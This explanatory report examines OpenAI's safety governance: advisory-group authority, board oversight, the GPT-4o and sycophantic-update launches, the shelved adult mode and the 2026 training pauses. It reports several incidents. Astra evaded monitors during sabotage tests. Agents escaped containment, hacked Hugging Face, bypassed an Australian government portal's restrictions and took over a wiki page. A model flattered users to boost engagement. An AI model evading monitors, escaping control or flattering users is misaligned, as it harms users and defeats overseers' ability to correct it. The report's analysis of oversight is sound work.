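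Astra gives some idea of how this works in practice. OpenAI disclosed early, on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out Critical capabilities. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that the model refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to get around its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for an earlier model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to carry out sabotage.

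The company was much less open about the decision itself. *Path to Astra* states that "we believe" the safeguards are sufficient, but neither it nor the overview identifies who made the decision or what the SAG recommended. There is no sign that anyone objected, but OpenAI could have published the same two documents if the SAG had objected and been overruled.

### The board's Safety and Security Committee

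Whether the board would step in over Heron depends largely on its Safety and Security Committee (SSC). When OpenAI set up the committee in May 2024, its members were three directors and six employees, including Altman, according to Gulf News' *New committee will spend 90 days evaluating the safeguards*. The chief executive therefore sat on the committee that was supposed to examine the company's safety decisions.

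In September 2024, after the committee had spent 90 days reviewing OpenAI's safety procedures, the company turned it into what it called an independent board committee, Jay Peters reported for The Verge. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair, and the other members were Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman. OpenAI gave the committee authority, "along with the full board", to delay a release until the company had addressed safety concerns. The wording leaves some doubt about whether the four members could delay a release if the rest of the board disagreed.

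Company leaders brief the SSC on the safety evaluations of major models, which should prevent a repeat of the ChatGPT launch. The briefing is less useful in Heron's case, because the chief executive who overruled the SAG would also be responsible for it. The committee can demand more information, but a director who has heard that Heron passed its review may not think to ask whether the SAG wanted another six weeks.

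In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware reached agreements with OpenAI that allowed it to adopt a new corporate structure better suited to raising capital. The SSC's oversight was a key condition, according to AllMind's *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*, a short news summary. Longterm Wiki's *OpenAI Foundation* places the committee in the nonprofit foundation rather than in the public benefit corporation that runs the business, and lists powers to require safeguards or halt a release. According to the wiki's own fact check, the source for this entry does not explicitly mention the power to halt. But the Bangladeshi news agency UNB, drawing on an Associated Press interview with Kolter, also reports that the committee can stop a release.

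A power to halt a release is somewhat stronger than a power to delay it, because a delay implies that the model will go out eventually. The attorneys general's involvement probably matters more. OpenAI gave the committee its authority voluntarily in 2024 and could have taken it back. If it tried to do so now, it would presumably have to explain the decision to two state governments.

The committee also has a wider remit than the SAG. UNB reports that it covers everything from weapons of mass destruction to the effect of chatbots on users' mental health. Mental health has never been one of the framework's tracked areas, and OpenAI removed persuasion from the list in 2025, choosing to handle it through usage rules and investigations of misuse. The SSC could therefore halt a chatbot that was harming its users, but under Appendix B it would not receive a SAG review that might alert it to the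 harm.

According to a campaign group, Kolter testified that the committee twice formally requested a delay. This seems to be the only public evidence that the committee has used its power. Executives may have complied because they knew the committee could compel them, or they may already have wanted more time. OpenAI's posts about the Astra release do not mention the committee.

### Which company answers to the law

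In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet the requirements of California's frontier AI law and the European Union's Code of Practice. OpenAI (2026) said the *Preparedness Framework* was still the foundation of its approach, and the new document refers readers to Appendix B for details of release decisions.

The framework specifies which OpenAI companies are legally responsible. OpenAI OpCo LLC must comply with the California law. OpenAI Ireland Limited is the official provider of OpenAI's most capable models in the EU and must comply with the European code. Its board oversees the risks "for EU purposes". OpenAI presents important changes to the framework to the Irish board and the SSC, and publishes them with its reasons within 30 days.

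It is unclear how much the Irish directors can do. The document does not state that they can delay a model or reverse a decision, and it contains no procedure for what happens if they object to releasing Heron in Europe when the chief executive wants a worldwide launch. They have good reason to ask questions because their company answers to European regulators. But their company is part of OpenAI's group, so they may find it hard to refuse a product that the rest of the group is selling.

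The framework names no individuals, but it lists the job titles of people who may propose changes to it, including the general counsel, the chief information security officer and the head of preparedness. OpenAI writes that a model with acceptable residual risk "may be approved", but identifies the approver only in Appendix B, as the chief executive or a delegate. It has not committed to publishing the delegate's name.

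The two documents also define serious harm differently. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A risk that could kill 500 people would count under that framework but fall below the *Preparedness Framework*'s definition of severe harm. For risks under the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI promises to record why it considers them acceptable, drawing on the SAG's recommendations "as available and appropriate". This wording seems to let OpenAI decide without the SAG's advice.

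### Advisers whom the decider appoints

The main objection to OpenAI's arrangement is that the person who receives the advice also chooses the advisers. A SAG member who opposed the Heron launch would need the chief executive's approval to serve another term. SAG members are also leaders elsewhere in OpenAI, so the chief executive influences their careers and their teams' budgets. Even without a threat, members might soften their recommendations in advance, as some of the ethics staff Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed did with their requests. OpenAI points out that regular appointments bring in fresh perspectives. It also points out that the SAG can consult independent experts, which may well help, but the SAG decides whether to do so.

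In OpenAI's defence, responsibility is clearer with one accountable person than with a committee. If seven people voted four to three to release Heron and something went badly wrong, each could blame the others, whereas under Appendix B the chief executive or a named delegate has accepted the risk. The 2025 scoring of AI companies' frameworks showed that few are this definite about who owns the risk. Advisers without a veto may also be more candid. If every negative finding automatically stopped a launch, product managers would have a much stronger reason to press the SAG to soften its findings.

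This is a good argument for a single decider, but not for letting the decider appoint the SAG. The SSC could choose the SAG's members and chair, and the chief executive would still make the decision and answer for it. OpenAI could also require leadership to send the SSC every SAG recommendation it rejects, with written reasons, before the launch. The chief executive would keep the same authority over Heron, and the directors would learn of the disagreement in time to act on it.

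## ChatGPT disputes between safety, policy and product staff

OpenAI first applied its *Preparedness Framework* to a major launch in May 2024, when it released GPT-4o, which ran ChatGPT for more than a year. Safety staff thought they had too little time to test it. Two later disputes, about an update that made the chatbot flatter its users and a plan to let it write erotica, fell outside the framework because the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) reviews only catastrophic risks.

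### GPT-4o and the fixed launch date

OpenAI unveiled GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, a day before Google's developer conference. *Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled* (Kahn, Goldman and Hays, 2024) cites sources who said Google was about to present a similar model and OpenAI wanted to draw attention away from it. One source said safety staff had nine days for their assessments and worked 20 hours a day or more to finish in time. They pleaded with Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, for a delay. Murati had sometimes postponed launches for them before, over commercial teams' objections, but this time she told them the date could not change.

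The Washington Post had already reported part of this in July 2024, in a story republished by the Sun Journal. The story's three sources said that testing took a single week and that OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began. One of them said, "We basically failed at the process."

OpenAI disputed the conclusion more than the facts. A member of its preparedness team, who spoke for the company anonymously, agreed that the testing took one week and had been "squeezed", but said a week was enough. He had foreseen the problem in April and agreed with Murati and other leaders that, if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that his team had already tested. The team rehearsed the tests, booked human evaluators in several cities and warned the SAG that it would have little time to study the results. A spokesperson, Lindsey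 Held, said that OpenAI "didn't cut corners", had held back some multimedia features for more safety work, and would allow more time in future.

The fallback plan is the strongest part of this defence because OpenAI could have responded to a bad result by launching a different model instead of cancelling the event, which gave managers less reason to dismiss such a result. But the plan worked only if testers could find a problem within the week. According to TechBriefly (2025), testers of the earlier GPT-4 had six months and discovered some worrying capabilities only after two months. The same article reported that testers of o3, a model OpenAI was preparing in April 2025, had less than a week, which is hard to reconcile with Held's promise.

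Some critics of OpenAI claim more than the evidence supports. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed in one of a series of lawsuits against the company, alleges that Altman personally overruled the safety team and compressed months of testing into a week. The press accounts describe Murati's refusal and a date set by OpenAI's leaders, but no such order from Altman. Some of the safety work also took place outside that week. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), more than 100 outside red teamers, people who attack a model to expose its weaknesses, worked on successive versions from early March until late June. They had about ten weeks before the launch and continued for six weeks after it, partly on voice features that OpenAI had not yet released.

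When GPT-4o launched, the safety team had not finished or verified its assessment, but its preliminary view was that the model was safe. A source told Kahn and colleagues that a safety researcher later found that the model seemed to exceed OpenAI's threshold for persuasion, the ability to change people's minds or get them to do something. OpenAI had rated this risk medium, but the researcher told coworkers that it might be high, which would have ruled out a release under the 2023 framework.

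OpenAI replied that the later tests had a methodological flaw. Its August system card rates persuasion as "borderline medium". The company also took confidence from hundreds of millions of people having used GPT-4o safely. This is weak evidence about persuasion, because people are unlikely to report that a chatbot has talked them into a false belief. Eight months after the system card, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework, a change that some of the critics quoted by Fortune singled out.

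Before the launch, safety staff judged that they needed more time to examine GPT-4o, though no one had found it to be dangerous. They could ask for a delay but not impose one. Murati had granted delays in the past but either could not or would not move this date.

A similar argument followed in September 2024 over o1, a model designed for harder reasoning. According to one of Kahn's sources, many of the teams under Murati thought it was not ready, but Altman wanted to show investors that OpenAI was ahead, and the company overruled the teams. Two members of the board's safety committee, Zico Kolter and Paul Nakasone, said in a statement that o1's release had demonstrated rigorous evaluations.

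### The update that flattered users

OpenAI also changes ChatGPT between big launches. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year. Part of each update uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines signals such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

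For the April 2025 update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People often prefer answers that agree with them, so the new signal probably rewarded flattery. OpenAI thinks that this and several other changes, which had each looked good separately, together weakened the main reward signal that had limited flattery. The resulting model showed what researchers call sycophancy. It praised users extravagantly, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

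Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reconstructed the decision for The New York Times in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers had built many candidate versions and kept the few that scored best on intelligence and safety. They then ran A/B tests, giving some users a new version and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. A version known internally as HH won.

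| Check before launch | Result for HH | Part in the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good | Supported the launch |
| Safety tests, mainly for misuse by malicious users | Among the best candidates | Could have blocked the launch |
| A/B test with a small group of users | Users liked it and, according to four employees, were likelier to return daily | OpenAI's stated reason for launching |
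| Hands-on trial by expert testers | It "felt" slightly off to some | Advice only |
| Test for sycophancy | None in the release process | None |

Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, ran the hands-on trial, which employees called a vibe check. Accounts differ on how clear the team's warning was. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told the Times that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy, and a team member described HH as too eager to prolong conversations and validate the user. Both accounts could be true if staff discussed sycophancy among themselves but the formal test results mentioned only an odd tone. Whoever approved the launch might then have seen a milder warning than the one the team was discussing.

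OpenAI says it considered withholding the update because of the testers' doubts, but chose to launch it "due to the positive signals from the users who tried out the model". Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update, though neither OpenAI nor the Times identified the person who gave final approval.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained immediately, and by Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw HH. That night staff changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Product staff could evidently reverse a release within days once they decided to.

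OpenAI went back only one version, to one from late March called GG, though Altman himself wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic. OpenAI kept GG because an older version would have lost its gains in mathematics, science and coding. According to the Times, hundreds of millions of people were again using GG, and OpenAI did not replace GPT-4o with a less validating default model until August.

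OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call" and promised to change how it approved updates. It would treat hallucination (stating falsehoods as fact), deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, based on proxy measurements or qualitative signals if necessary, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also planned tests for sycophancy, a trial phase for volunteers in some cases, and public notes on the known limitations of even small updates. If OpenAI keeps to this, a vibe check could stop a launch, but Model Behavior did not get a veto, so someone else still has to agree that the testers' concerns are serious enough.

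### Why the usage figures won

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust automated tests and A/B results over the vibe checks (Willison, 2025). The mistake is understandable. The testers had a feeling that something was wrong, but no agreed scale for measuring it or threshold for acting on it, while the product team had figures for how many people preferred HH and how many came back.

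When Turley's team began tracking hourly, daily, weekly and monthly use in early 2023, some colleagues at OpenAI asked why it mattered whether people used ChatGPT. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned had become an important measure of success. Flattery can raise that rate, so the flattery that worried Model Behavior may have been one reason HH did so well.

An A/B test is also a poor way to find harm that is rare or slow. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in their conversations. At that rate, a trial with 10,000 users would include about seven such people, far too few to affect an average. Some of the people the Times described had talked to the chatbot for weeks or months, whereas a user who clicks thumbs-up is judging a single answer. In its first post-mortem, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused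 too much on short-term feedback" (*Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 2025, from a copy on its community forum).

OpenAI also had no competing figure for harm. In March, Altman had forwarded his lieutenants some strange emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had. But the company's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and were not yet searching conversations for signs of distress. OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance, but their work was not part of the release process. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, so OpenAI lacked one because of its priorities rather than the limits of the technology.

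One warning was backed by data from autumn 2024, when OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes. This does not prove that heavy use harmed them, because lonely or unwell people may talk to a chatbot more. But it does mean that a rising return rate could come from people who find ChatGPT useful or from people who cannot stop using it.

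Hannah Wong, an OpenAI spokesperson, defended the measure, saying that people return to a product because it is useful. That must be true of most of them, and expert testers can be wrong about what users need. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, outside researchers found it safer in conversations about mental health, but some users found it cold and felt they had lost a friend. In October, Turley declared a "Code Orange", writing that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by year-end. There is no evidence that anyone weakened a safeguard to reach it, but staff who wanted a less engaging chatbot now had to argue against a written target.

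Plaintiffs make stronger claims. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after long conversations with GPT-4o. Fortune (2025) reported his parents' allegation that OpenAI's systems detected how serious those conversations were but let them continue because the company put engagement first. OpenAI expressed sympathy and said it was reviewing the filing. Raine died two weeks before HH was released, so that update played no part in his death, but he was using the chatbot when GG came out in late March.

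In October 2025 the family amended its complaint to allege that OpenAI had twice removed protections against suicide to increase engagement, according to the lawyers' summary, *News Alert* (2025). The allegation rests partly on company documents. TIME reported that OpenAI's 2022 guidelines required the chatbot to refuse to discuss self-harm, but that before GPT-4o's launch the company changed them so that the model "should not change or quit the conversation", while still forbidding it to encourage self-harm. The documents do not establish why OpenAI changed the rule. A safety specialist might have recommended the same change, because a flat refusal can leave someone in distress with nobody to talk to.

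In June 2026, New York's attorney general sent a subpoena for documents on user engagement and retention, according to Reuters' *OpenAI under investigation by group of state attorneys general, source says* (2026). On 14 October, eight other states sued OpenAI, alleging that it tested its models too little and used sycophancy and imitation of emotion to make users dependent, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The allegations are unproven, but the lawsuits may produce internal messages that would show who weighed the testers' doubts against the return rate, and how.

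### The adult-content feature

OpenAI staff had argued about erotica before ChatGPT existed. In 2020, Replika, an app for creating AI companions, ran on one of OpenAI's models, and many users had sexual conversations with their companions. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, considered this risky for vulnerable people. Colleagues replied that adults should be free to do as they liked. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its models for adult content.

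In October 2025 Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would soon allow erotic conversations for verified adults. He had not told his staff first, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. Anyone at OpenAI who objected after the announcement was asking the chief executive to withdraw a public promise.

OpenAI's leadership had also changed since the GPT-4o launch. In 2024 Murati oversaw the research and technical teams and was often caught between them and commercial staff, so both safety complaints and product deadlines could reach her. When she left that September, Altman told employees he would oversee the technical staff himself for the time being. The American Bazaar noted that by the time of the dispute over erotica, OpenAI had a separate chief executive of applications, Fidji Simo, who was in charge of its consumer products.

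This split has something to recommend it. A single executive answers for what the products do to people, and researchers do not have to run a consumer business. But it can also mean that no one below the chief executive has authority over both sides of a dispute. In this case the chief executive was the feature's main sponsor. (OpenAI changed the structure again in July 2026, when it merged safety and research.)

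Ryan Beiermeister, the vice-president of product policy, was one of those who objected to "Adult Mode". She was worried about users' wellbeing and children, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI fires executive who opposed ‘Adult Mode’ for alleged discrimination* (2026), which summarizes reporting by The Wall Street Journal. Altman defended the feature as a way to treat adults like adults.

OpenAI dismissed Beiermeister in early January 2026, after she had been on leave. The company told her the reason was sex discrimination against a male colleague. She called this "absolutely false" in a statement that The Currency reprinted from the Journal. OpenAI said, as TechSpot also reported, that she had made valuable contributions and that her dismissal was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

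The public evidence does not show who is right. An executive who opposes a product can also mistreat a colleague, so a company can have a valid reason for a dismissal that also suits it. Either way, OpenAI dismissed a senior critic of the feature while still developing it, and other employees could not be sure that her objections had not contributed to the decision.

The plan also had critics outside the company. In October 2025 OpenAI appointed eight specialists in behaviour and mental health to an Expert Council on Well-Being and AI to guide how its products deal with users, according to EMARKETER's *Well-being meets Wild West*. The company said it would ask the council how erotica might affect people. When it briefed the members in January, three months after Altman's announcement, they unanimously opposed the plan. They expected some users to become emotionally dependent on the chatbot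 and minors to get access to the erotica. One member warned of a "sexy suicide coach", referring to people who had killed themselves after growing attached to ChatGPT.

OpenAI continued to develop adult mode, as Engadget reported in *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. The council could advise the company but could not block or delay the feature.

The advisers were concerned about minors, and OpenAI planned to restrict erotica with software that estimates a user's age. It began rolling out this software in January for ChatGPT's consumer plans. At one point the software classed minors as adults about 12% of the time. ChatGPT had roughly 100 million users under 18 each week, so that error rate could have opened the feature to about 12 million of them. Many would never have looked for it, and OpenAI may have improved the software since, but even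 a much lower error rate would have affected many children.

In early March OpenAI postponed ChatGPT's adult mode for the second time. The company said it wanted to concentrate on other products, Sherwood News reported, but Outlook Business' *OpenAI Delays ChatGPT ‘Adult Mode’ Rollout Amid Internal Pushback and Tech Issues* attributed the delay to the advisers. On 25 March the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the plan indefinitely after objections from staff, advisers and investors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). Employees had asked what erotica had to do with the company's mission. According to Briefly's *OpenAI "indefinitely" shelves plans for erotic ChatGPT*, investors did not see why OpenAI should risk its reputation for a product that would earn comparatively little.

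The release changed, but it is hard to say how much the safety finding contributed. OpenAI shut down its video app Sora in the same week, which supports its explanation that it was cutting back to its main products. heise online's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode*, also relying on the Financial Times, described investors' criticism and internal resistance as decisive. The council had been unanimous since January, but the company kept working on adult mode for about two more months, which suggests that the advisers' opinion was not enough by itself.

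The critics also had an advantage that Model Behavior had lacked a year earlier. Nobody had used the feature, so the product team had no A/B test showing that people liked it and came back. The most prominent number in the dispute was the age check's error rate, which counted against a launch. If OpenAI had first tested erotica on a small group of willing adults, the return rate might well have looked excellent.

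OpenAI has said it wants to wait for long-term research, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that in September 2026 ChatGPT still restricted erotic content, and that OpenAI was still considering the adult content option but had set no launch date.

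## OpenAI in 2026: safety placed under research

In July 2026 OpenAI merged its safety and research teams under one vice-president, Mia Glaese. About a month later it announced that it had paused some training for safety reasons, and it paused again in September. These pauses were an early test of the new structure, but OpenAI has disclosed little about who made the decisions.

### One head for research and safety

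OpenAI had already disbanded a related group, Mission Alignment, that February and moved its seven employees to other teams, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. The group promoted the company's stated aim that artificial general intelligence should benefit everyone, and had taken over some of AGI Readiness's projects in 2024. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist".

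In July Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems since 2024, told staff that he was leaving. WIRED reported that his departure followed a reorganisation set out in a memo by Mark Chen, the chief research officer. Glaese, who had been vice-president of research and head of alignment, became vice-president of research and safety, and the safety teams would report to her. Saachi Jain, who had previously led safety teams at OpenAI, became interim head of safety systems. Glaese reports to Chen, according to a blog post, *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*.

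| Staff | Led before by | Reporting line afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Systems | Johannes Heidecke | Saachi Jain (interim), then Mia Glaese, then Mark Chen |
| Alignment research | Glaese, as vice-president of research | Glaese, as vice-president of research and safety, then Chen |
| Preparedness | Dylan Scandinaro | A lead for each subject, then Jain |
| Mission Alignment | Joshua Achiam | None (closed in February) |

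The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* reports that OpenAI put safety under a research leader for the second time in under two years. The change may therefore be smaller than the new job titles make it appear.

Chen linked the move to speed, writing in the memo that "we are training models at a much faster cadence" and that release cycles had become much shorter. He wanted safety work to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. This is a reasonable response to what happened with GPT-4o, when safety staff got about a week at the end. Researchers who work alongside the training team can find a problem while it can still be fixed by changing a training run, before launch plans are under way.

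The Next Web reported that critics thought a safety team inside research would have less leverage to delay or block a product. When research and safety have separate heads, a dispute they cannot settle goes to someone above both, who hears two opinions. Glaese can now settle many such disputes alone, and Chen or Altman may never learn of them. As head of alignment, she may well give safety a lot of weight, but the arrangement depends on her judgement, and her successor's may be different.

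Achiam also resigned, a few days before the news of Heidecke's exit, according to Gizmodo. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reported that the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, left in August after less than a year. The safety exits are weak evidence of a quarrel about safety, because OpenAI was also losing commercial executives as it prepared to go public. TNW cited a count of twelve executives gone by August. Still, an employee worried about a model that August would have had to go to managers who were new in their posts, one of whom was serving only temporarily.

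### The dispute over the Preparedness team

According to the disputed Financial Times report, OpenAI also disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, though nobody appears to have lost a job. Scandinaro, who joined from the rival developer Anthropic in February to run the team, moved to studying the implications of AI that improves itself. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* reports that the decision came days after OpenAI disclosed that models being tested had escaped and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

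A spokesperson told TNW that the team still existed and that its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. When TNW published this reply on 18 August, the Financial Times had not withdrawn its story.

For a release, having someone whose job is to combine the three specialists' results matters more than whether the specialists, who share a boss, are still a team. Suppose a model scores just below the thresholds for both cyberattacks and self-improvement. The specialist in each area could truthfully report that it had passed, but a model that can do a fair amount of both may be more dangerous than either result suggests. Noticing this would have been Scandinaro's job. Now it presumably falls to Jain, who also runs the rest of Safety Systems, or to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), whose members have other jobs too.

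If OpenAI's statement is accurate, the specialists report through Jain and Glaese to the head of research, so they are more exposed to the research schedule than to sales targets. TNW's worry that judgements about the most dangerous models now belonged to people "inside the teams shipping the product" would then be not quite right. The spokesperson did not name a new head of preparedness, although OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* gives that post a role.

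### What OpenAI paused between July and October

OpenAI stopped work several times that summer and autumn, and set different conditions for resuming.

| What stopped | Evidence | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|
| July: frontier models in research clusters that could run code or use tools with internet access | The Hugging Face incident | A check of each workload, with extra controls where needed |
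| From 7 August: work on the unreleased model Astra that fell short of new security rules | Tests that could not rule out Critical cyber capability | A move to environments that met the rules |
| Two weeks, announced on 18 August: reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | The incident, the Astra tests and rapid progress in research | Hardened research environments and wider monitoring |
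| Also announced on 18 August: the largest planned reinforcement learning run | The same | More evidence of alignment from smaller runs |
| 20 September to 1 October: training, evaluation and tool use by the most capable models | A research model's escape from a restricted environment | Validated fixes and more adversarial testing |

Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the August pause was the first time OpenAI had stopped any of its development over safety concerns. The company has not said who ordered it. Under the Preparedness Framework, the SAG would have made a recommendation about Astra, and Altman or a delegate would have made the decision. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, briefed reporters, and Glaese also commented on the pause, so research leaders at least had to defend it in public. Press accounts of the September pause do not identify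 a decision-maker either.

The evidence in August concerned both a past failure and a possible future one. The Hugging Face incident had exposed gaps in how OpenAI contained and monitored its own models. The company had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, and it acknowledged that it had not monitored every training run in which a model used tools. Astra was not involved in the incident, but staff were concerned about what it might be able to do and acted before they were sure. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration of its plans to delay the release (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

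The security work OpenAI had to finish included stronger isolation for any program a model had written, and network controls designed so that one break-in could not by itself open a path to the internet. OpenAI moved safety and alignment research to the new environments first. On 18 August, a significant amount of Astra work was still on hold. "We are very far from everything running back to normal," Glaese said, according to Forkast.

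The condition for the largest run was much vaguer. OpenAI wanted "more evidence of alignment before proceeding", but its announcement did not specify what score would be good enough or who would judge it. By November the company was offering an outside assessor, METR, access to its "largest reinforcement learning run to date" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). A run of record size had evidently gone ahead by then, though it may not have been the one on hold.

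The September pause began after a research model that was supposed to be offline contacted an external chatbot while trying to answer a research question. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. If this alert fell under OpenAI's 30-minute rule from August, staff stopped the run about two hours late.

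No product manager was pressing for a launch, and the finding had reached a person almost immediately. Perhaps whoever acknowledged the alert assumed that the automatic system had worked. But OpenAI eventually decided not to resume training that model and to start a new run with better alignment. Companies rarely disclose that they have abandoned a model because of a safety finding.

### Findings or headlines?

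Safety moved into research in July, and by August research was stopping its own work. The merger may not have caused this, but it may have helped OpenAI find the computing power for the new monitoring, which the company estimated added roughly 20% to the computing power needed for the work it covered. A safety team outside research could have asked for that, but an executive in charge of both can weigh it directly against other research.

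The new structure probably contributed little to the Astra finding, though, because it was only weeks old and the threshold that Astra approached dated from long before. In June, before the merger, OpenAI had tightened its controls as its models neared the top threshold for biology, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*. The Preparedness Framework already required safeguards during the development of a Critical model, so some of the August pause would probably have happened whoever Jain reported to.

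There is a good deal of evidence for the less flattering explanation, that OpenAI stopped training only because it had been publicly embarrassed. Its agents had cooperated through their message board for months before the attack on Hugging Face. TechSpot reported that in June an agent got around restrictions on an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics, and that the authorities heard about it only in September. According to Fortune (2026), another group of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki page, and the company had failed to disclose it. OpenAI has not linked any of its pauses to the Australian or German incidents. The first pause it announced came after a well-known company had been hacked, when OpenAI was preparing to go public.

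OpenAI told reporters that the August safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", though it conceded that the incident had made the work more urgent. But in its own announcement, the company listed the incident first among its reasons for slowing down.

The earlier inaction is also weaker evidence than it looks. Forlini reported that OpenAI's employees did not know about the message board, which conflicts with the claim that a team had noticed it in May. Either way, managers do not seem to have rejected a clear warning. OpenAI was bad at detecting the risk, but that does not show what its leaders would have done if they had known.

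The September pause is better evidence that a finding can stop training. OpenAI says it paused training on 20 September, the day of the escape, and it announced the pause several days later. But by then the Senate was investigating the Hugging Face attack and Altman had publicly supported slower development, so continuing to train would have been very hard to defend if news of the escape had leaked.

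The Hugging Face incident in July probably made OpenAI's leaders more willing to stop work over an internal finding than they had been in the spring. It is hard to tell whether the merger also had an effect, because there is no case of a similar finding between the incident and the merger.

The pauses are also weak evidence of how OpenAI handles launches. The company continued to work on products for customers throughout the August pause, and it released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning. The White House official's remark suggests that Astra's launch slipped, but the planned date was not public, so outsiders cannot tell by how much. Chen and Glaese were mostly delaying their own division's work, and holding back a product that another executive has promised to customers would be a harder test of the new reporting line.

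### Reviews and safety cases

In May, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applied its risk process to models released outside the company, but only "in some cases" to models that staff used internally. By November, OpenAI required one review before a model could move from research to staff use and another before release. In the Heron example, employees began using the model for their work while testers were still examining its pathogen result. Under the November rules, someone would have to consider that result before employees got access.

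OpenAI has also added controls at the research stage, where both escapes began. It now trains its frontier models without live internet access and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. Work also stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). If it works this time, the automatic stop is probably the more important control, because the long delay in September came before anyone gave an order.

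In late September OpenAI proposed requiring its staff to produce "structured safety documentation" before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would give reviewers a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other safety-critical industries have long used such arguments.

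An ordinary test looks for a dangerous ability. A safety case starts with a claim, and whoever wants to proceed must produce the evidence for it. One of the outside assessors, Apollo Research, will examine four claims of this kind about OpenAI's models:

- training did not give them a reason to subvert their developers' control;
- demanding tests do not provoke them to try;
- they have not tried while staff were using them;
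- the company would be able to detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

The third claim depends on the fourth, because a clean record means little if the monitors cannot detect what a model is planning. Once staff have written the argument down, a reviewer can find its weakest point and ask for more evidence there.

Safety cases shift the burden of proof. In 2024, GPT-4o's testers ran short of time but had found nothing alarming, and OpenAI went ahead with the launch. Under a safety case, running short of time would leave a claim unsupported, and the model should wait. It is uncertain how strictly OpenAI will apply this standard. The company calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to match the rigor of those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings complexity that nobody planned for.

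Most of the people who know enough to write a safety case for a training run work under Chen, and since July the safety staff best placed to criticise it have worked under Chen too. They can still disagree, but it would help if someone outside OpenAI also read the safety case.

### Outside assessors inside OpenAI

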